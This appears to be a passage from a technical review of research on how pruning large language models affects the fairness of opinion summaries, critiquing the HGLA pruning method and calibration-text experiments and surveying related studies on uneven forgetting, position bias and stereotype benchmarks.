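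On tweets, neither the calibration text nor the pruning method clearly matters more. Most of the percentages are fairly close to what chance would give, and the largest is 48%, for the calibration text with TinyLlama at 40% sparsity. The tweet scores are also noisier, probably because they come from fewer summaries.

Even where the calibration text seems to matter, the results don't show how to choose it. At 40% sparsity, calibrating on right-leaning tweets gave Llama 3 and TinyLlama their best average BUR but gave Gemma its worst, although all three models leaned left before pruning. Balanced text did not reliably help either. Averaged over the three models and four methods, BUR with balanced text was within one percentage point of the average for the two one-sided sets on both tasks.

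### Repeated draws

Huang and colleagues report only one calibration set of each kind per task. A difference between the balanced set and the negative set could therefore come from the particular reviews in them rather than from their balance. Finding the same difference at several sparsity levels wouldn't rule this out if the same reviews were used at every level.

When GBLM-Gradient pruned TinyLlama with the mixed-output set, the unfair rate of its review summaries rose by 4, 8, 12 and 15 percentage points at the four sparsity levels. The rate never rose by more than 7 points with the biased-output set or 2 points with the fair-output set. The mixed-output set was worse than both at every level, although a mixture of biased-output and fair-output collections would be expected to give a result between the two. The mixed set may have contained unusual reviews, or the researchers may have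 assembled it in a way that changed more than its balance. The second explanation is more plausible because the mixed-input set also did badly with this method at 30% and 40% sparsity.

A cleaner experiment would draw ten calibration sets of each kind and prune the model with every method on each set. The variation between draws of the same kind would show how large a difference between kinds could arise by chance. Testing every pruned model on several groups of reviews would separate the noise in the fairness test from the effect of pruning.

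With four methods and seven kinds of text, this would take 280 pruned models for each original model at one sparsity level, instead of 28. That is a lot of computing, but not unusual, since Williams and Aletras compressed models 1,800 times for their study. Adding general web text as an eighth kind would be useful because it would show whether calibrating on this usual default leads to less fair summaries than calibrating on opinions.

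## Pruning by high gradient and low activation

High gradient low activation (HGLA) pruning removes weights that GBLM-Pruner tends to protect. Huang and colleagues, who designed it, conclude that it "can better maintain or even improve fairness compared to existing methods". The rates of unfair summaries give this conclusion some support, mainly for political tweets. However, the largest gains they report are in SPD, and most of those seem to come from mixing two scales.

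### Changing the model on purpose

The four standard methods are designed to change the model as little as possible, but a model that writes slanted summaries has to write differently to become fairer. HGLA is therefore designed to change the model. Huang and colleagues suppose that some weights contribute little when the model reads the calibration text but strongly affect what it writes. Removing those weights should alter the summaries without harming the model's ability to read.

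Using calibration text from only one side is meant to control which way pruning shifts the summaries. All three models lean left on tweets, so a user would run right-leaning tweets through the model, find the weights that receive only weak signals from them, and remove those with high gradients. Huang and colleagues expect the resulting summaries to differ from the unpruned model's and to be less biased.

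But changing a slanted summary doesn't necessarily make it more balanced. A model whose summaries are 59% left-leaning can move to 50% or to 70%. The gradient norm in the score measures how strongly a weight affects the loss, but not in which direction. The loss measures how well the model predicts the calibration text, so a weight can have a high gradient without affecting the balance of a summary at all. And if pruning does shift the summaries towards balance, nothing in the method prevents them from overshooting an even split.

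### The score

HGLA divides Wanda's score by the size of the gradient:

HGLA score = |weight| × norm of the input's activations ÷ norm of the gradients

The method then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A high gradient lowers a weight's score under this method but raises it under GBLM-Pruner, which adds the gradient term instead of dividing by it. Two weights from the earlier example layer show the difference.

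| | Weight 1.0 | Weight −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the activations | 1 | 2 |
| Wanda's score | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Norm of the gradients | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| GBLM-Pruner's score | 2.0 | 1.32 |
| HGLA's score | 100 | 600 |

If each method has to remove one of the two weights, GBLM-Pruner removes −0.6 and HGLA removes 1.0. Multiplying the size of each weight by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much removing it changes the loss. The estimate is 0.0012 for −0.6 and 0.010 for 1.0, so by this measure HGLA's choice changes the loss about eight times as much.

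Removing high-gradient weights is risky. When Das and colleagues tried subtracting the gradient term, which also pushes high-gradient weights towards removal, they got the perplexities above 9,000 mentioned earlier. The first version of HGLA had similar trouble. According to Huang and colleagues, the gradients dominated the score and some models collapsed, so they added a step that puts gradients and activations on the same scale:

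normalised gradient = gradient × (mean of Wanda's scores ÷ mean gradient)

Both means cover the whole matrix, so the bracket is a single number that multiplies every gradient in the matrix. This can't change which weights have the lowest scores. For the two weights above, treated as a tiny matrix, the means are 1.1 and 0.006, and the bracket is about 183. HGLA's scores fall from 100 and 600 to 0.55 and 3.27. The second score is still six times the first, so HGLA still removes the weight 1.0.

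The printed step therefore can't explain how the collapse was fixed, at least if HGLA compares weights within a row or a matrix, as the standard methods do. The step would matter if the program compared scores across different matrices. It could also matter if the original scores were too large for the computer's number format, because many would then become infinity and be impossible to rank. Or the program may not follow the formula. Huang and colleagues write that they normalised "the inverse of the gradients", but the formula rescales the gradients themselves. Anyone who builds HGLA from the printed formula should check whether this step changes anything.

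The "low activation" half of the name is also a problem, because the hypothesis requires low scores to indicate weak inputs, and they don't reliably do so. In y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a small change in w₁ has twice the effect on y if x₁ is twice as large. Doubling an input's activations therefore doubles the gradients of its weights, as long as the rest of the network stays the same. HGLA divides one by the other, so the doubling cancels out. Within a row, a low score mostly means that the weight is small, or that its input is active at the tokens where the output most affects the loss.

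HGLA also takes more time and memory than Wanda because it needs gradients. Das and colleagues needed 71 seconds and 62 gigabytes of GPU memory to compute them for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The time hardly matters, and the same gradients can be reused at every sparsity level. But the memory could be an obstacle for someone pruning a model because they lack a large GPU.

### One-sided calibration text

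Huang and colleagues compare HGLA most closely with Wanda, using calibration text from only one side. The table gives the results at 40% sparsity. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Task and calibration text | Model | SPD, Wanda | SPD, HGLA | BUR, Wanda | BUR, HGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, right-leaning | Llama 3 | −0.128 | 0.170 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| | Gemma | 0.038 | 0.112 | −0.027 | 0.047 |
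| | TinyLlama | 0.006 | −0.258 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Tweets, left-leaning | Llama 3 | −0.156 | 0.092 | −0.020 | 0.100 |
| | Gemma | −0.030 | −0.153 | 0.013 | −0.007 |
| | TinyLlama | −0.082 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Reviews, negative | Llama 3 | −0.050 | −0.112 | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| | Gemma | 0.027 | 0.219 | −0.016 | 0.033 |
| | TinyLlama | 0.072 | −0.065 | −0.018 | −0.013 |
| Reviews, positive | Llama 3 | −0.045 | −0.040 | −0.019 | 0.010 |
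| | Gemma | 0.008 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| | TinyLlama | 0.126 | 0.061 | 0.010 | −0.013 |

Wanda's BUR figures for tweets come from the paper's appendix. The body of the paper has the left-leaning and right-leaning figures the other way round, but the appendix version fits the UER scores better.

HGLA performed best with Llama 3 on tweets. With right-leaning calibration text, it lowered the left-leaning share of the average summary from 59% before pruning to about 51%, while Wanda raised it to about 66%. HGLA also reduced the unfair rate by ten percentage points with either side's tweets as calibration text, and it improved UER. Summary quality doesn't explain HGLA's advantage over Wanda, since at this sparsity HGLA's ROUGE-1 scores were 0.18 and 0.21 and Wanda's were 0.18 and 0.19.

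Pruning overcorrected TinyLlama's summaries, which initially leaned slightly left, at 54%. After HGLA removed 40% of the model's weights using right-leaning tweets, about 67% of the average summary leaned right. SPD therefore worsened by 0.258, although the summaries had moved in the same direction as Llama 3's. BUR, however, improved by nearly seven points. The two metrics can't both describe these summaries well, since a typical split of one third to two thirds would fail the fairness test. The pruned model's style may be affecting the sentence classifier, or the text matching may be missing a real shift.

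The political leaning of the calibration tweets seems to affect the slant of summaries after HGLA pruning, as measured by SPD. At both 30% and 40% sparsity, all three models wrote summaries further to the right after calibration on right-leaning tweets than on left-leaning ones. This fits the observation by Huang and colleagues that calibration text opposed to the model's own slant works best. The observation holds less well for reviews. All three unpruned models favour praise, so negative reviews should be the better choice, but at 40% sparsity, calibrating on them left Llama 3 and TinyLlama with a larger slant than calibrating on positive reviews did.

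Across all four sparsity levels, HGLA is fairer than Wanda by SPD in 26 of 48 comparisons, only slightly more than the 24 expected by chance. Both methods improve SPD by an average of 0.04 on reviews and make the average slightly worse on tweets.

The other measures favour HGLA more clearly. By BUR, it is ahead of Wanda in 32 comparisons, level in three and behind in 13. On average, HGLA lowered the unfair rate by 1.9 percentage points on tweets and 1.6 on reviews, whereas Wanda raised it by 0.6 and 0.2. By UER, HGLA is ahead in 34 or 35 comparisons, because two tables disagree on the sign of one figure. The average advantage of about two percentage points is small, and the 48 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same test sets. Still, an unlucky baseline can't explain the advantage, because both methods' improvements are measured from the same unpruned model.

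### Balance at the cost of quality

Gemma's improvement of 0.219 on reviews is the largest in the table, but at that level of pruning the model no longer wrote good summaries. The table below shows what happens to Gemma's review summaries as HGLA, calibrated on negative reviews, removes more weights.

| Sparsity | Change in SPD | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.013 | 0.271 | 0.863 |
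| 20% | −0.034 | 0.264 | 0.861 |
| 30% | −0.004 | 0.201 | 0.838 |
| 40% | 0.219 | 0.117 | 0.810 |

Fairness improved only at the last step, where ROUGE-1 was less than half its value at 10% sparsity. Calibration on positive reviews gave the same pattern, with an improvement of 0.140 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.155. Wanda's scores for Gemma stayed at about 0.23 at 40% sparsity. A shopper would probably be worse off with HGLA's version, since a summary has to contain opinions for their balance to matter. Huang and colleagues cite Gemma's reviews as a case where HGLA helps and Wanda does little, but they don't mention the loss of quality.

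The results at 10% sparsity are also strange. Gemma's review summaries had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.22 to 0.24 and BERTScores around 0.83 with the standard methods, but 0.27 and 0.86 with HGLA. Changing which tenth of the weights is removed should not improve the summaries this much. Gemma's and TinyLlama's tweet summaries show a similar jump.

One possible reason is that the HGLA runs used different text-generation settings. If so, those settings could explain part of the difference in fairness between HGLA and Wanda. At 10% pruning, HGLA's quality scores on Llama 3 are close to those of the other methods, so Llama 3 gives the most trustworthy comparison.

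### Differences that count as significant

Huang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether HGLA's scores differ from Wanda's. The test ranks the differences between paired scores by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly have the same sign. They apply it to SPD, UER and SOF for each model, sparsity level and one-sided calibration set, for a total of 144 tests. They do not report tests for BUR, one of the measures on which HGLA does well.

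HGLA differs significantly from Wanda in 37 of the 144 tests. If the methods were the same, about seven tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the methods do produce different summaries. The differences are more common after heavier pruning, with 23 of the 37 at 30% and 40% sparsity.

HGLA's model was less fair than the unpruned one in 18 of the 37 significant cases, so a significant difference isn't necessarily an improvement. For SPD, HGLA was fairer than Wanda in six of the 15 significant results and less fair in nine. For UER, HGLA was fairer in all seven. The other 15 are for SOF, whose calculation is unclear, and in three of those the two methods' published changes are identical to three decimal places.

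The test can also detect a change of direction that has little to do with fairness. At 20% sparsity with left-leaning calibration text, TinyLlama's SPD worsened by 0.037 with HGLA and 0.025 with Wanda. These amounts are nearly the same, yet the difference is significant, possibly because HGLA's raw scores leaned slightly right and Wanda's slightly left.

### The other five calibration sets

HGLA's best figures come from the five calibration sets that are not one-sided. On reviews at 10% sparsity, the paper's main SPD table shows improvements of about 0.2 for TinyLlama, 0.3 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Gemma with each set. No standard method improved SPD by more than 0.12 at that sparsity.

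The mismatch of scales described earlier for Gemma affects all five sets other than one-sided text. With one-sided text, the published improvement equals the unpruned model's SPD minus twice the absolute value of the raw score, but with the other sets the raw score is not doubled. Doubling it changes Gemma's improvement with balanced text from 0.378 to −0.027, a slight loss of fairness.

The table shows what the doubling does to HGLA's average results on reviews.

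| Model | Sparsity | One-sided text | Other five sets, published | Other five sets, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Gemma | 10% | −0.01 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| TinyLlama | 10% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 40% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| TinyLlama | 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The mismatch means either that Huang and colleagues forgot to double the raw scores for these five sets, which makes the improvements too large, or that they printed those scores on the full scale and the improvements are correct.

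The first reading is much more likely. If the second were right, HGLA with balanced text would have cut the favourable share of Gemma's summaries from 89% to 70% by removing a tenth of the weights, while HGLA with one-sided text left it at about 90%. The standard methods produced 28 versions of Gemma at that sparsity, and the share changed by no more than about one percentage point in any of them. The unfair rate also changed little, improving by 0.9 points, and UER stayed the same.

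The recalculated averages at 10% sparsity are also close to those for one-sided text, as expected when so few weights are removed. The standard methods' results for tweets at 10% sparsity include the doubling even with balanced text. For example, for Llama 3 pruned with Wanda, 0.187 − 2 × 0.159 = −0.131, and the published figure is −0.130.

If the first reading is right, HGLA's SPD results on reviews look ordinary. At 40% sparsity, Llama 3's SPD worsened by an average of 0.13 across all seven calibration sets, which is similar to the result with the GBLM methods, while SparseGPT improved it by 0.10. On tweets, the correction removes Gemma's average gain of 0.14 at 10% sparsity with the five sets. It also raises TinyLlama's average loss at 40% sparsity from 0.04 to 0.18, because most of those versions overshot to the right.

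Huang and colleagues use averages over all seven sets to support their claim that HGLA consistently matches or beats the other methods, so the SPD part of that claim is doubtful. The mismatch does not affect the one-sided results, the BUR, UER and SOF scores, or the human ratings.

### The unfair rate over all seven sets

BUR doesn't have the scale problem, so it allows a fairer comparison across all the calibration sets. The table gives HGLA's average improvement, and the last column gives the best of the four standard methods at 40% sparsity.

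| Task and model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Best standard method, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, Llama 3 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 (Wanda) |
| Tweets, Gemma | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 (Wanda) |
| Tweets, TinyLlama | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 (GBLM-Pruner) |
| Reviews, Llama 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 (SparseGPT) |
| Reviews, Gemma | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 (GBLM-Pruner) |
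| Reviews, TinyLlama | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.06 (SparseGPT) |

At 40% sparsity, the method lowered Llama 3's unfair rate on tweets by between 5 and 13 percentage points with all seven calibration sets, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the one-sided text. Balanced tweets lowered the rate by 9 points and one-sided tweets by 10. The same method raised the rate at 10% and 20% sparsity, so whatever causes the improvement appears only after heavy pruning.

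The unfair rate may have dropped partly because the summaries lost content. With left-leaning text, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.23 at 30% sparsity to 0.18 at 40%. With right-leaning text, it fell only from 0.24 to 0.21, but the unfair rate dropped as much as it did with left-leaning text. Huang and colleagues report HGLA's quality scores only for one-sided text, so the quality of the other versions is unknown.

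On reviews, SparseGPT is a better choice than HGLA for Llama 3 and TinyLlama at 40% sparsity. It lowered their unfair rates by two and six percentage points, respectively, while HGLA raised them by two and three. HGLA did best with Gemma on reviews, but at 40% sparsity Gemma's review summaries had deteriorated badly, at least when the input text was one-sided.

### What human readers preferred

Huang and colleagues also included HGLA in their human comparison of TinyLlama's review summaries at 30% sparsity, which used negative reviews as the calibration text. Three paid online workers judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the winner.

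The workers agreed fairly often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.555, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each of the two summaries on the page was chosen about half the time, any two workers agreed on about 78% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on about two thirds. Huang and colleagues call this agreement "substantial", but a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate on the scale most researchers use.

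The ranking of the five methods uses the Elo system from chess. Every method started with a rating of 1400. After each comparison, the winner took points from the loser, and took more if the loser had the higher rating. HGLA finished first with 1450.6, followed by SparseGPT with 1420.3 and Wanda with 1404.2. GBLM-Gradient came last with 1350.0.

A gap in Elo ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins:

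expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

HGLA's 30.3-point lead over SparseGPT means readers would be expected to prefer HGLA's summary in 54% of pairs. Against GBLM-Gradient, the expected share is 64%.

HGLA's lead over SparseGPT is also fragile. One comparison can move a rating by at most 16 points, but reversing its result moves both methods' ratings by 16 in opposite directions, which changes the gap by 32. If HGLA won its last direct comparison with SparseGPT, the opposite result would have put SparseGPT first. With 100 pairs and five methods, each method took part in about 40 comparisons, which gives a standard error of around eight percentage points on its share of wins. So few comparisons can also hide a larger advantage, because the ratings start out equal and move apart gradually.

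The choice of setting probably helped HGLA. Huang and colleagues chose it because fairness had improved there, and HGLA had the largest BUR improvement of the five methods, at 0.058. With the same calibration text but at 40% sparsity, HGLA raised TinyLlama's unfair rate by about one percentage point, while SparseGPT lowered it by six. Readers might well have preferred SparseGPT's summaries at 40% sparsity.

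The readers' choices support the view that, in this one setting, HGLA's summaries were at least as balanced as those from the other pruned versions. The readers never saw summaries from the unpruned TinyLlama, so their choices can't show that pruning with HGLA made the model fairer.

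## Why removing weights may change whose opinions a summary reports

Huang and colleagues measured how fairness changed after pruning but did not test why. They suggest that pruning removes what models learned about minority opinions and unusual cases. Pruned models might also copy more from the source, or lose a preference they learned in training. Or pruning might damage the text in ways that distort the fairness scores. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from other tasks, and several could apply to the same model.

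### Uneven forgetting in image classifiers

The idea that pruning harms some cases far more than others comes from work on images. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed the smallest weights from networks during training. They trained 30 networks for each share of weights removed, to separate the effect of pruning from chance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%. But accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average in 170 classes, and in 637 classes when 90% of the weights were removed. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

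The researchers then picked out the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' answer. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Eighty-five people examined a sample and found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected images.

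In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked for harm to particular groups of people. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights increased the rate at which networks wrongly labelled people as blond by 49.5% for men, but by only 6.3% for women. The researchers link this difference to the rarity of blond men, who made up only 0.85% of the training photographs.

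The other error rates complicate that account. Before pruning, the networks wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of non-blond men as blond, so the 49.5% increase is only about half a percentage point. Failures to recognise blond hair rose by 8% for men and 40% for women, although they were already far more common for men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

Medical images provide clearer evidence that rarity matters. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that pruned classifiers lose more of their ability to recognise rare diseases than common ones, whichever pruning method is used. The suggested reason is that a network trains on enough images of a common disease to learn several overlapping ways of recognising it, so it can lose a few and still recognise the disease, but it has fewer ways of recognising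 a rare one.

### A theory of unequal losses

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can increase a model's loss on one group's data:

extra loss for group a ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × d + ½ × λₐ × d² + smaller terms

Here d is the distance between the original and pruned weights, treated as two lists of numbers. The gradient gₐ is the slope of the group's loss, and the curvature λₐ measures how quickly that slope can get steeper.

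Small groups tend to have large gradients because training stops when the groups' gradients, scaled by their share of the data, cancel out. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training data and group B supplies 10%. At a minimum of the total loss, 0.9 × g_A + 0.1 × g_B = 0, so B's gradient is nine times as large as A's and points in the opposite direction. A small change to the weights that helps A therefore hurts B nine times as much.

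Curvature tends to be larger for groups whose examples the model predicts with low confidence. In a two-way choice, it depends partly on p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one answer. This product is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%.

In a test on photographs of faces, Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern. With heavy pruning, the network's accuracy held steady or rose for White people, who made up 42% of the data, and fell sharply for the smallest ethnic category, which made up 7%. But in another of their tests, the gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 0.179 at 30% sparsity to 0.134 at 90%.

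The formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, so a group with a higher limit won't necessarily lose more. It also fits magnitude pruning best, because removing the smallest weights keeps d as small as possible. Wanda and SparseGPT may remove larger weights if those weights receive weak inputs.

### Later tests on text and speech

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the first image study with text. They pruned two older kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, using eight methods and 30 training runs per setting. At 50% sparsity, the pruned and unpruned versions of BERT gave different sentiment labels to 9–13% of film reviews. Across the datasets, the affected texts were longer and had more difficult words. They came from both rare and common categories, but not the most common ones, which suggests that difficulty matters more than rarity. However,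 all eight methods train the model after removing weights, and the models only classified text rather than summarizing it.

A more recent study, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026), removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes sound and passes it to a language model. Removing two of 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Removing eight widened the error-rate gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The ratio between the two groups' error rates stayed at about two to one, so pruning raised both rates roughly in proportion to their original levels. On a second dataset, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

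### When neither side is rare in the source

The pruning study uses balanced sources, so neither side is rare in the prompt. Forgetting could still be uneven, because it depends on how often each kind of text appeared in training. In the speech study, the system transcribed Black speakers least accurately even though they contributed more test recordings than any other group.

Most online product reviews are favourable, so language models were probably trained on more praise than complaints. If so, pruning should damage their handling of complaints more, and their summaries should shift further towards praise. Llama 3's summaries did this under heavy pruning with the GBLM methods, but SparseGPT shifted them the other way. The prediction for political tweets is unclear because nobody has established which side was rarer in the models' training data.

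Pruning could also affect one side more because its reviews are harder to process. "Great chair" is easier than an account of how the footrest came loose after a month. If so, the damage should be greater for longer and more complex reviews, and the gap between the sides should shrink when their reviews are equally long and complex.

### Copying more from the source

Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* that pruning can make summaries more faithful. They used SparseGPT and Wanda to remove half the weights from five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The models then summarised documents from five datasets of news, legal terms and medical trials. The researchers used automatic measures to estimate the risk of hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support.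 The pruned model had a significantly lower risk in 284 of 300 comparisons.

Human readers saw a smaller benefit from pruning. In 100 pairs of news summaries, they judged that the unpruned 7-billion-weight Llama 2 hallucinated more in 31 pairs and the pruned version in 14. For Mistral, the figures were 12 and 10.

The researchers suggest that pruning removes knowledge stored in the weights, which forces the model to rely on the document. Work on question answering supports the claim that pruning removes stored knowledge. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) measured how many weights could be removed before accuracy dropped by 5% of its original value. When the models had to answer from memory, 30–40% of the weights could be removed. This rose to 50–60% when the prompt contained the evidence, and to 70% when the prompt contained a made-up answer that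 contradicted what the models had learned.

The evidence that pruned summarisers copy more is less consistent. Chrysostomou and colleagues found that Mistral's summaries shared more words with the source from 20% sparsity onwards. In the Llama 2 models, the overlap fell until 30% sparsity and exceeded the original level only at 50%. By one measure, though, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 pruned with Wanda had a lower hallucination risk at 30% sparsity, which more copying can't explain. Copying may also play little part in the fairness results, which only cover sparsity up to 40%.

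This study's findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, although they contrast the two, because a model that copies only from favourable reviews invents nothing and still writes an unfair summary. Readers also thought the pruned Llama 2 left out more important information than the original in 18 pairs, and that the original left out more in 5. News summaries can't show whether those omissions would affect both sides of a dispute equally.

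### Which part of the source a model copies

Copying could make summaries less fair if a model draws mainly on the start of the prompt. Suppose four favourable and four critical reviews appear in random order and the model copies only from the first two. Both will come from the same side in 3/7 of cases, or about 43%. Those summaries will be entirely one-sided, even though the slant averages to zero over many products.

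Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested how the order of tweets affects summaries, using 25 sets of 90 tweets, 30 in each of three dialects. They measured how similar each summary was to each dialect's tweets. The average gap between the highest and lowest similarity was 0.09 to 0.14 when they grouped the tweets by dialect, and 0.04 when they shuffled them. With grouped tweets, most models favoured whichever dialect came first. Claude 3 Opus had nearly the same gap in every order, so the effect depends on the model.

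Results for newer models are mixed. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one from each side and one neutral, in all six possible orders. Although the prompt asked for a fair overview, the summaries were slightly closer in meaning to the first article, whatever its stance. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of order when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. That analysis averaged over blocks of twenty comments, so it could have missed an advantage for the first one or two.

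These studies did not compare models before and after pruning, so we don't know whether pruning strengthens the effect of order. Huang and colleagues do not state the order of the opinions in their test prompts. If one side always came first, more copying from the start would increase the average slant towards that side. If the order was random, more copying would increase the share of unfair summaries (BUR) while moving the average slant (SPD) towards zero. TinyLlama's review summaries changed in this second way under the GBLM methods, though that doesn't prove position was the cause.

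### Losing a learned preference

The unpruned models may have learned their preference for praise from favourable reviews and advertising, or, in Gemma's case, partly from instruction tuning. If the preference depends on weights that matter little for reading the source, pruning could weaken it and make summaries fairer. HGLA is designed to do this.

Jin and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their pruned models lost much of their factual memory but could still follow the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned. But a preference for praise may be spread over far more weights than a fact such as the name of a novel's author. Pruning also doesn't always weaken learned biases, since Mistral's social bias score rose after pruning.

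If pruning weakens a preference, the slant should shrink towards zero without reversing, and models with a strong slant have the most room to change. SparseGPT's effect on Llama 3's review summaries fits this pattern. Gemma's results do not, because Gemma had the strongest preference for praise and the standard methods barely changed that preference. It is also hard to explain by weakening alone why HGLA shifted TinyLlama's tweet summaries from slightly left-leaning to clearly right-leaning.

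### Damaged text and misleading scores

Pruning could change the fairness scores without changing which opinions the model tends to select. Suppose a summary has two favourable and two critical sentences, for an SPD of zero. If pruning makes the model repeat one of the critical sentences twice more, SPD falls to −0.33, although the summary contains no new opinion. Readers found the pruned Llama 2's summary more repetitive than the original's in 9 of the 100 pairs, and never found the reverse.

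Summary length also affects fairness. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for summaries of one, three or five sentences, the three-sentence summaries were the fairest and the one-sentence summaries the least fair. They also found that making the model's choice of words more random improved BUR and UER but made the summaries harder to read. A pruned model that writes noisier text could score as fairer for the same reason.

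This explanation best fits the most extreme changes in SPD, which came mostly from badly damaged models. It is less convincing for Llama 3's gains under SparseGPT, where quality held up.

Damage from pruning may also appear suddenly. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a pruned model's ability to answer questions can collapse, while its ability to predict text declines fairly smoothly.

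### Why ROUGE and BERTScore miss these changes

A summary can become less balanced while staying equally similar to its reference. Suppose a reference has equal amounts of praise and criticism. A summary that shares eight words with the praise gets the same ROUGE-1 score as an equally long one that shares four words with the praise and four with the criticism. If pruning reduces the model's ability to report criticism more than praise, it could make a balanced summary one-sided without changing its score.

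The reference summaries may also be skewed. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 human-written summaries of Yelp reviews and found that 68% were unfair when measured by word matching, compared with 21% of GPT-3.5's. When measured by BARTScore, 56% of the human-written summaries were unfair, compared with 64% of GPT-3.5's. If a reference favours praise, a pruned model that loses its own bias towards praise may get a lower quality score for writing a fairer summary.

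These scores also don't reliably reveal copying. On one news dataset, pruning Llama 2 with SparseGPT barely changed BERTScore, from 85.42 to 85.36, while a measure of how well the source supported the summary roughly doubled. Olabisi and Agrawal similarly found that reordering the tweets changed the balance between dialects but left text quality about the same.

Severe damage usually lowers the scores, but repetition may partly hide the damage. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) warns that longer texts can get higher ROUGE scores by duplicating parts of the reference.

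### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test for copying by position by giving each model the same reviews twice, once with the praise first and once with the complaints first. The difference between the two summaries measures the effect of order. If pruning makes models rely more on the start of the prompt, this difference should grow with sparsity. Tracing copied phrases back to individual reviews would show whether copying causes the difference.

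To test whether uneven forgetting explains the slant, researchers could ask the model a factual question about each review, such as what the buyer thought of the footrest, before and after pruning. If it does, accuracy should fall more for the side that loses space in the summaries. Matching the two sides' reviews for length and complexity would then help researchers tell whether accuracy fell more because that side's reviews were harder to understand or because similar text was rarer in training.

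Researchers could measure a model's preference for praise without having it write anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two equally long summaries of the same balanced reviews, one favourable and one critical. If pruning weakens this preference, the two probabilities should move closer together, while the model's answers about individual reviews stay equally accurate for favourable and critical ones. Repetition and broken sentences couldn't affect the comparison, because the wording is fixed.

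To check for misleading scores, researchers could remove repeated sentences, compare summaries of similar length and count the distinct opinions from each side. If a change in fairness disappears after this, damage to the text probably caused it. Researchers could also make the unpruned model's word choice more random until its summaries match the pruned model's in quality. If its fairness scores change by the same amount, the pruned model's change can be explained without assuming that pruning removed anything specific to one side.

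The order test would be the easiest to run first, since it needs only the existing pruned models and the same reviews in a different order.

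## Pruned models on other bias tests, and pruning with a bias term

Most research on pruning and bias concerns stereotypes about people, such as whether a model assumes that a woman will fail her driving test. As with summaries, the effect of pruning varies with the model, the method and the measure, and a model badly damaged by pruning can get a better bias score because it no longer answers properly. Some researchers have built pruning methods to limit stereotyping, but nobody appears to have tested them on summaries of opinions.

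### Questions with no answer in the text

UnQover and BBQ are collections of multiple-choice questions about short texts. In an example from Proskurina and colleagues, Susie and Charles are taking a driving test, and the question is who is likely to fail. The text gives no reason to choose either, so the unbiased answer is "not stated". UnQover consists of such questions about gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion. BBQ covers nine characteristics, including age and disability, and also has questions whose text contains the answer, which test whether a model follows a stereotype even when the text contradicts it.

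In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) score BBQ by how often a model picks the stereotyped answer:

bias without evidence = stereotyped answers ÷ all answers

bias with evidence = stereotyped answers ÷ (stereotyped + anti-stereotyped answers)

Proskurina and colleagues instead report how often the model picks "not stated", so a higher score is better. A model that guesses at random among three answers scores about 33%, so damage from pruning can raise a low score or lower a high one without changing how the model treats the groups.

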